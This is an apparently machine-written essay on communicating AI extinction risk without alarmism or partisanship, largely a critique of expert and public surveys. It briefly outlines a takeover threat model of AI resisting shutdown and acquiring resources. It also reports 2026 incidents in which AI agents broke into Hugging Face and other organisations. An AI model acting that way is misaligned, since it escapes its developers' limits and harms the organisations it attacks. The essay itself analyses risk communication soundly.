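# Communicating AI risk to the public without hysteria or partisanship

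## What has to be communicated and what counts as failure

Public communication about AI risk means telling people outside the field what advanced AI might do to them, how likely that is, and what anyone can do about it. Scientists, AI companies, campaigners, journalists and governments all do it, with different aims. The hardest part is explaining existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Researchers disagree widely about how large that risk is, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it. Most research on how to talk about it comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, much of it predates the AI incidents of summer 2026, and advocacy groups paid for some of it.

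The case for the risk starts with companies trying to build systems that outperform people at most mental work. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a system will pursue in situations they haven't tested. A system with an unintended goal and more skill than its overseers would have reason to keep people from switching it off and to acquire money, computers and influence, since those help with almost any goal. If it succeeded, people might be unable to regain control. In other versions of the argument, a person or a state deliberately uses a powerful AI against everyone else.

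Many AI researchers find this unconvincing. In the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, that a fully automated economy is a long way off, and that people would have a chance to intervene at every step towards one. They called extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", though not an impossible one. Their argument is weakest on persuasion. An AI that needs people could talk them into helping it. The essay's remedy is to train people to resist manipulation as they now resist phishing emails, but that training might not work against a far more able manipulator.

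### How extinction became a public subject

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, followed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No one from Meta's leadership signed.

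The statement was deliberately brief. Its organisers wrote in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion" (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave Vincent a blunter reason: the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The statement contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, which presumably made it easier for people who disagreed on all three to sign. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

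In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California predicted that any group that builds superhuman AI with methods like today's will kill everyone on Earth. They went much further than the signatories of 2023, who had asked for the risk to be treated as a priority.

In July 2026, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at three organisations. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the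 industry to coordinate the pace of its progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. These break-ins are good evidence that agents can exceed the limits their developers meant to set. The claim that AI could cause human extinction still needs a longer argument, and an honest communicator makes that clear.

### Framing, and how to measure its effect

Framing means choosing which aspect of a subject a message puts first. A journalist can accurately introduce the same AI system as a threat to human survival, a threat to office jobs or a source of new medicines. According to Entman (1993), in *Framing*, a frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy, though a given text need not do all four. If a message puts extinction first, the problem is loss of control, the cause is a race between companies, and the natural remedy is to slow the race. If it puts jobs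 first, the cause becomes employers' decisions, and retraining or a tax on automation looks like the sensible response.

Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people for certain; programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose A. A second experiment described the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain; under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain option. Both programmes save 200 people on average, and only their description changed between the experiments, so the wording alone accounts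 for the reversal.

A frame also leaves things out, and one of the oldest disputes about AI communication is over what talk of extinction leaves out. Richards and colleagues argued that regulators and researchers have finite attention, and that focusing on extinction would leave less of it for surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. The distraction hypothesis, that talk of extinction from AI draws attention away from the harms AI does now, is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test it.

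An ordinary poll is poorly suited to that. Suppose a poll finds that people who have read a lot about AI extinction care less about biased hiring software. The reading may have changed their priorities, but people who never cared about hiring software may also be the ones who read about extinction, or age or party may explain both. A survey experiment rules out the last two explanations by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. One group might read about extinction, another about present harms and a third nothing at all. Because the groups are chosen at random, they start out alike, on average, in age, party, education and earlier worry, and also in traits nobody thought to measure. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

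How big a gap between groups chance alone can produce depends on the number of people in each. With 1,000 people per group and answers near 50 per cent, chance will regularly produce gaps of up to about 4 percentage points, so a 2-point effect from such a study means little. Survey experiments also usually measure what people answer minutes after reading one message, with nobody arguing back, which is quite different from how people encounter the subject in ordinary life.

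### Parties

Polarisation is a growing difference between the views of rival parties' supporters. Suppose 60 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans favour compulsory safety tests for AI models, and two years later the figures are 75 and 45. If the parties are of equal size, the national average is still 60 per cent, and a communicator who tracks only that average will miss the new 30-point gap between the parties.

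Politicisation is the process by which parties and their allies turn a question into a contest between them. AI extinction would be politicised if one party's leaders campaigned on it, the other party's leaders mocked it, and voters learned which answer belonged to their side. Voters learn this from party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leader stands that supporters use to form their own position. President Trump's vow in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, reported by the Associated Press, is such a cue. A fight over AI can be fierce without being politicised in this sense. Bareis and colleagues describe California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and which would have required safety testing and made large developers legally liable. The bill drew loud opposition, but the governor who vetoed it was a Democrat, and Democrats also controlled the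 legislature.

Media scholars often use "politicisation" in a narrower sense, for something they can count. Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, measured how often politicians appear in news stories. They noted that a high count is not bad in itself, since rivals who unite against a danger also appear often in the news. It becomes a problem when the coverage also differs sharply by party, because people then tend to follow the leaders they trust and reject conflicting information, even from experts. Politicians can evidently come to dominate coverage of a new danger quickly. In the 6,985 American stories the researchers analysed from spring 2020, politicians' presence in newspapers jumped within a single week of March, whereas Chinn, Hart and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*,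 found a gradual rise over three decades. Both studies examined news texts, not readers' minds, so Hart and colleagues could only suggest that the coverage may have contributed to the division in public attitudes.

### Two failures that can be checked

Whether a message has failed depends first on what its author wanted it to do. The US National Academies' research review *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) distinguishes five aims, from sharing the excitement of science to changing people's policy preferences. If a reader follows the whole argument for existential risk and still opposes any slowdown, a communicator who wanted to inform has succeeded, but one who wanted to persuade has failed. Agreement therefore can't serve as a general measure of success. Hysteria and politicisation are failures under either aim, and an outsider can look for signs of both.

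Hysteria is fear or certainty beyond what the cited evidence supports. Excess certainty is easiest to find in the text, by comparing each claim with its source and checking whether "may" has become "will". The 2023 statement passes this test because it makes a claim about priorities. But the press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which reads as a claim that the two dangers are of similar size, and the signatories had not signed such a claim. Excess fear has to be measured in the audience, by asking readers how likely they now think extinction is and comparing their answers with the estimates in the message. Another sign is that readers come away convinced that no action by anyone could make a difference, a much more confident prediction than the evidence allows.

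Deciding how much fear is too much requires an opinion about AI, whereas comparing a sentence with its source does not. Risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction comes to an expected 800,000 deaths, and a one-in-twenty chance to 400 million. A message in the tone of a wartime broadcast might be overwrought if the lower figure is right and restrained if the higher one is. Richards and colleagues distrust this multiplication. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. If a loss counts as infinite, any probability above zero makes it outweigh every finite loss. That is a fair objection to using infinite losses, but it does not settle how probable extinction is.

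The academic literature has not settled how dangerous AI is. Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Their criticism deserves weight, but they searched two journal databases in September 2024 and acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Anyone who calls a warning hysterical is therefore relying on some estimate of the danger and should state it.

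Understating a real danger is also a failure, and potentially the more harmful one, since people who hear that a hazard is remote have no reason to prepare for it. "Extremely unlikely" is a claim about probability, as is "everyone dies". Richards and colleagues give reasons for the first claim but no number, so a reader cannot tell whether they mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. There is a separate dispute about how alarming the wording should be once a communicator has settled on an estimate.

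AI risk has become politicised when people's party predicts their views on it better than what they know does. A researcher can check this by asking respondents about their party, their knowledge of AI and their view of a policy, such as a law on safety testing, then seeing whether party or knowledge better predicts that view. In a survey experiment, the researcher can add a party leader's endorsement to one group's message and a relevant fact to another's, then compare how far each moves opinion.

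A gap between the parties in views on AI does not by itself show that a message caused it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, before most of the public argument about AI. Republican officials supported government regulation of AI significantly less than Democratic officials did (a coefficient of −0.363, p < 0.001), and they were also less supportive of safety rules and of audits of hiring software for bias. Yet they also expected AI to do less good for well-being and community health. People who expect less good from a technology would ordinarily want more regulation of it, so the officials' general views of government probably explain more of the gap than their beliefs about AI do. The surveys covered officials rather than ordinary voters, but a communicator who finds such a gap should check whether it is growing before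 blaming any message for it.

### Why more information is not enough

Experts usually respond to public fear or indifference with facts, relying on the deficit model, the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information. The National Academies committee said that a lack of information does not fully explain the disagreement. People may understand what scientists know and still disagree or not act on it, because they also weigh their own goals, needs and values. The committee acknowledged that people sometimes do need more facts, or clearer ones.

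Radiation illustrates the problem. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reported that surveys in the United States and elsewhere consistently find the public afraid of nuclear power and nuclear waste but fairly relaxed about medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Most radiation experts see less danger than the public does in nuclear plants and more in X-rays and radon. Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, pointed to people's trust in those who manage a technology and to the direct benefit they get from it, as patients do from X-rays. Ignorance of radiation alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because we would expect it to make people misjudge all four in the same direction.

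His earlier article *Perception of risk* (1987) described what else people weigh. Experts' ratings of a hazard tend to follow the number of deaths it causes in a year. Lay people also respond to dread and unfamiliarity. Dread includes catastrophic potential, lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity is greatest when a hazard is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Extinction through AI would score high on nearly all of these. The hazard is new and could kill everyone, ordinary people have little say in it, and a few companies stand to collect much of the profit while everyone bears the risk. Lack of control and unfairness are real features of the situation, so it isn't irrational for the public to react to them, and explaining how language models work doesn't remove them.

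Trust is as awkward for AI as it was for nuclear power, because some of the people warning about AI also sell it. In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times also asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. But most radiation experts were calmer about nuclear power than the public was, whereas some of the most eminent AI experts are raising the alarm. We therefore need surveys, rather than an analogy with nuclear power, to establish the direction of the expert-public gap, which is the measured difference between AI researchers' and lay people's answers to the same or a similar question.

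Communicators have several tools for closing such a gap, based on different ideas of what causes it. A consensus message states how many experts agree on something. It is closest to the deficit model because it supplies a missing fact. Efficacy information tells people what can be done about a danger and by whom, so it addresses concerns about control. In deliberation, a cross-section of citizens questions experts in a structured discussion and then gives its view. Only deliberation requires the experts to listen, so it may address objections about fairness and trust that information does not.

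## Finding out what experts and the public believe

Arguments about what AI researchers think of extinction often cite two figures from different survey teams. In one survey, researchers put the risk at 5 per cent. In the other, only 3 per cent of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry. The teams asked different questions, so the figures are not competing estimates of the same thing.

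### Asking for a probability

The 5 per cent comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed the field four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

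The mean is three times the median because a few very high answers raise it without changing the median. If ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent, their median is 5 and their mean is 16.4, much like the real results. None of the ten thinks the risk is 16 per cent, and the two highest answers make up almost three-quarters of the total. A communicator who quotes only the mean mostly reports the views of the most worried respondents.

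AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, reported them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or higher.

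The median doubled, but the mean rose by only two points. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can stay the same for years and then jump to the next round number. If two in every hundred of the pooled respondents had said 5 per cent instead of 10, the median would have dropped below 10 again. The new figures are consistent with somewhat more worry than in 2023, but "researchers' fear of extinction has doubled" would be a poor summary of them. They also predate the break-ins of summer 2026 by a year and a half, so they can't be a reaction to those events.

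There is little newer evidence. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. About 30 per cent thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34 per cent preferred a slower pace, 34 per cent a faster one and 29 per cent the current one. Opinion may have changed since then, but the two teams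 worded their questions differently, and with only 103 respondents in the newer poll, chance alone can shift a result by about 10 points in either direction.

Researchers' forecasts about AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked instead about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a difference of more than 69 years in the 2023 round. If a change of wording can shift these forecasts by half a century, the same researchers' estimates of extinction risk are probably rough too, and quoting them to one decimal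 place makes them look more precise than they are.

Some researchers reject the exercise. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their objections to the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people already convinced of the danger. For several questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations that promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI among the main threats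 to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that she had written about the counterarguments herself.

Dietterich's objection about assumptions does not apply to the question that produced the 5 per cent figure, because that question does not assume any particular kind of AI. Anyone who found the idea absurd could answer 0. His refusal to take part is a bigger problem for the survey than his argument. If researchers who dislike the premise decline to take part, those who remain will tend to give higher probabilities than the whole field would, and AI Impacts cannot tell how much higher.

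### Asking for the greatest worry

In a survey from June and July 2024, a team at University College London avoided probabilities and asked AI researchers, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came top with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came to 3.4 per cent. The team presented this figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

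The result is compatible with AI Impacts' figures. A researcher might think AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and a 95 per cent chance of flooding the next election with fake videos. If she can name only one worry, she may well name the videos. If every researcher thought and answered this way, AI Impacts would report a median of 5 per cent and the UCL team would find nobody who put existential risk first. But someone who puts extinction at only 1 per cent may worry about it most because it would be so much worse.

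AI Impacts' surveys show that researchers can take the risk of extinction seriously and still be more concerned about deepfakes. In the 2024 round, the group asked respondents how concerned they were about various developments over the next thirty years. Eighty-three per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, 77 per cent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In the same survey, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 per cent.

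The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the UCL team divided its categories. The team separately counted worries about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will act on human values and stay under human control, and these made up another 4.0 per cent. It had further categories for advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0), although AI Impacts had asked about disempowerment and extinction in the same question. Together the five categories come to 12 per cent at most, since some answers may fall into more than one. A communicator could therefore defend a figure well above 3 per cent for researchers who worry most about losing control of AI. But everyday harms would have to be grouped just as broadly, and nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so ordinary misuse stays well ahead however one groups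 the answers.

Both teams heard from only a small part of the field. The UCL team invited 99,516 authors and calculated its response rate of 7.6 per cent from the 7,595 who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it. After excluding some of them, including those who had not given consent, the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of the people it had invited. By the same stricter count, the response rate of AI Impacts' 2024 survey falls from 10 per cent to 8.

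O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future and sheds little light on how uncertain and divided they are. Writing papers on machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to forecast the fate of humanity, but answers from 0 to 100 per cent clearly show the division. Journalists hide this division when they report only the median. Asking for a single worry, on the other hand, doesn't distinguish a researcher who dismisses extinction from one who ranks it a close second. Grace has defended her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she argues that people underrate it because of misunderstandings. O'Donovan and colleagues cite her reply as a response to the choices made in both surveys.

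### Who counts as an expert

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so each team had to compile its own list. AI Impacts used authors who had published in six prestigious venues. This probably leaves out many people at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that it also leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics. The UCL team took names from an online archive of preprints, so its list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. More than three-quarters of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, wrote to people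 in the United States who had presented or published at 21 conferences. The conferences' subjects included business, policy and ethics as well as engineering.

The choice of which experts to survey can change the result. Among Pew's experts, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. The overall figure was 56 per cent, which implies that roughly three in four of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 per cent. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts who worked for companies. A journalist who interviews only professors may therefore give a different account of expert opinion from one who interviews only engineers in industry, even if both report accurately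 what they were told.

In the UCL survey, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across the board, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, only 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Even a sample made up entirely of people who agreed would therefore have produced a low figure, which suggests that the form of the question did more than the choice of experts to keep the figure low.

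When people choose whether to take part, who takes part can affect the results more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before an event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at between 40 and 60 per cent. It attributes the difference from AI Impacts' 5 per cent partly to who had chosen to come. A similar problem affects the video interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and another, Neel Nanda, at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through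 its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people are very worried, but not of how many are.

Expert panels' findings can also sound more alarming than they are because of how the panels define catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an earlier forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group,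 produced an estimate of about 3 per cent for the chance of extinction from AI this century. The two results are compatible because most of the catastrophes in the first would leave nearly everyone alive.

About 760 of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 put the risk at 10 per cent or higher. Saying that half of all AI researchers do so assumes that the nine in ten who didn't reply resemble the one in ten who did, and nobody knows whether that is true. Dietterich's refusal suggests that sceptics of the risk may be missing, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve. "Half of those who answered" is therefore safer than "half of AI researchers".

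A chatbot is no substitute for any of this. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question and found that they put the risk at 10%, the same as the researchers' median from 2024. Models learn from text in which such figures appear, so their agreement adds no independent evidence, and a communicator who asks one what experts think may get an old, widely reported figure.

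### Four gaps between experts and the public

Experts and the public differ in at least four ways: the benefits they expect from AI, how likely they think catastrophe is, which harms they put first, and how much they trust those in charge. A message that might narrow one of these gaps could easily leave the others unchanged.

Experts expect much more benefit from AI than the public does, and several teams have measured the gap. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Among experts, 76 per cent expected AI to benefit them personally and 15 per cent expected it to harm them, while 24 per cent of the public expected personal benefit and 43 per cent expected harm. Most experts (73 per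 cent) also expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. Correcting for the number of men among the experts would narrow the 39-point gap in expectations for the country by only 6 or 7 points.

The British public is also more pessimistic about AI than researchers are. Only 9 per cent of the researchers surveyed by the UCL team thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. More than a third of the public surveyed did not believe AI could have any positive effect on people's lives, a view shared by fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries, but the UCL team checked its British respondents separately and found no substantial difference on any major issue.

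Many AI scientists see high risks as well as high benefits in AI, although these averages might suggest that experts are simply less afraid. In *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public using latent profile analysis, which groups people by their whole pattern of answers instead of averaging each answer across everybody. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists, 40.9 per cent, was ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. Another 20.6 per cent of scientists and 4.4 per cent of the public were positive, while 9.5 per cent of scientists and 25.3 per cent of the public were sceptical. Most of the rest were "ambiguous", presumably without a clear view either way.

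If the sceptics are the people who see high risk and little benefit, 50.4 per cent of the scientists and 46.5 per cent of the public see high risks, while 61.5 per cent of the scientists and 25.6 per cent of the public see high benefits. On that reading, the two groups differ much more over AI's benefits than over its risks, so reassuring the public about risk would make little sense as a way to bring its views closer to those of the scientists.

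Experts may expect larger benefits partly because they expect AI to do more, sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of experts and members of the public numerical questions about AI's progress. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, draws on 68 of these forecasts. On questions about what AI will be able to do, public and expert views matched only 9 per cent of the time, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time. The median expert thought generative AI would assist 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought it would assist 10 per cent.

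For that last figure, the body of the AI Index chapter is more reliable than its list of highlights. The highlights put the experts' forecast at 80 per cent of working hours, but the body gives 18, as does Portfolio. The chapter also puts the difference between experts and public at 8.2 points, which fits 18 and rules out 80. The experts also disagreed among themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave odds of about 81 per cent that AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave odds of only about 30 per cent.

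The gap over the probability of catastrophe matters most for a message about extinction, and the evidence on it is the weakest. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. Fifty-three per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent that it would become too advanced for humans to control. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll from September 2026, after the summer's incidents, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

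The public's 53 per cent and the researchers' 10 don't show that the public is five times as frightened, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability. Nobody knows what number the Americans who ticked "somewhat likely" had in mind. Some might have meant 60 per cent. Others might have meant 10, which they could reasonably consider very likely for the end of the world, and in that case they agree with the median researcher. The researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment, which the pollsters' did not. Public agreement with the 2023 statement on extinction doesn't show how likely people think extinction is, since the statement concerned priorities and gave no probability. Measuring the gap would require asking both groups the same question, with the same choice of answers, at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest.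 According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, it asked in late spring 2026 about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people.

Experts and the public mostly agree on which harms matter most. When the UCL team gave its researchers the same list of harms that the Office for National Statistics had given the British public, both groups picked the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people. In Pew's surveys, 70 per cent of experts and 66 per cent of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 per cent of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The main exception was job losses, which highly concerned 56 per cent of the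 public but only 25 per cent of experts.

Neither group tends to bring up extinction unprompted. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, discussed the public's views in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025. When her team asked Americans to describe AI's main risks in their own words, respondents wrote mostly about the erosion of human abilities and relationships. A notable share did mention *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so the idea of a hostile machine is familiar even to people who don't list it first. As with the researchers, not raising extinction first doesn't mean they consider a catastrophe improbable. More of them might put it first now, a year later and after a summer of incidents.

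The experts also overestimated how often the public interacts with AI. Nearly 80 per cent of those Pew surveyed thought that people in the United States do so almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27 per cent of adults said they did. A newer Pew figure in the AI Index, from 2025, is 31 per cent. The experts may be less wrong than this suggests, because people don't always notice the AI inside a navigation app or a news feed. Still, a writer who assumes that readers use AI constantly will take for granted things that most of them have never experienced.

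Experts and the public both have little trust in those in charge. In Pew's surveys, 56 per cent of experts and about six in ten members of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and 53 per cent of experts and 62 per cent of the public lacked confidence that it would regulate effectively. Most also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives (57 per cent of experts and 55 per cent of the public). Experts were much more likely to trust the technology itself. According to Yam's figures, 51 per cent of experts would trust AI to make important decisions, compared with 13 per cent of the public.

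Poll results on trust vary especially with the wording of the question and the country. In a 2025 survey in the AI Index, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 54 per cent globally. In a Pew survey from the same year, 44 per cent of Americans trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Another American survey in the AI Index chapter included a "not sure" option when asking whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough. More than a third of respondents chose that option, and only 41 per cent expected too little regulation. Many of Pew's six in ten may therefore not hold that view very firmly.

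The table sets the main results side by side. Only the row on catastrophe compares answers to different questions.

| Gap | What the survey teams asked | Experts | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | Will AI have a positive effect on the US over 20 years? | 56% yes | 17% yes | McClain and colleagues |
| Expected benefits | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 9% yes | 28% yes (UK) | O’Donovan and colleagues |
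| Probability of catastrophe | Experts: probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. Public: how likely is AI to destroy humanity? | Median 10% | 53% "somewhat" or "very" likely (US) | Portfolio; SmarterArticles |
| Priority among harms | Highly concerned about inaccurate information? | 70% yes | 66% yes | McClain and colleagues |
| Priority among harms | Highly concerned about job losses? | 25% yes | 56% yes | McClain and colleagues |
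| Trust in those in charge | More worried about too little regulation than too much? | 56% yes | About 60% yes | McClain and colleagues |

Much of the public and many experts already believe that AI is dangerous and that governments may do too little about it, so a warning that says this matches their views. Most Americans do not believe that AI will make people's lives better. A message promising that it will may fit public opinion better in other countries, since 59 per cent of people across the 30 countries in the AI Index's main survey thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

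### Three sentences from one survey

A communicator usually has room for one sentence on what experts think, and could use AI Impacts' December 2024 survey to write a frightening sentence, a reassuring one or a fair one.

The sentence "AI experts say there is an 18 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity" is misleading. The figure is the mean, which the most worried respondents pull up, and at least half of those who answered gave 10 per cent or less. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. The words "there is" make guesses sound like a measurement. Gizmodo reported the 2023 round similarly, writing that "there's a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". It used the lower figure, but it attributed a single estimate to researchers whose answers ran from 0 to 100, left out disempowerment and added a loss of control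 that the question had not mentioned.

*"Most AI experts are not seriously concerned about an AI catastrophe."* This claim also has a basis in the data, since only 43 per cent of respondents rated AI that causes a catastrophe as a substantial or extreme concern. But a reader will conclude that most researchers consider the danger negligible, when about half of them put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10 per cent or more. The question about concern covered only the next thirty years, while the one about extinction set no time limit, so a researcher who expects trouble in 2080 could report low concern on the first and a high probability on the second without contradiction.

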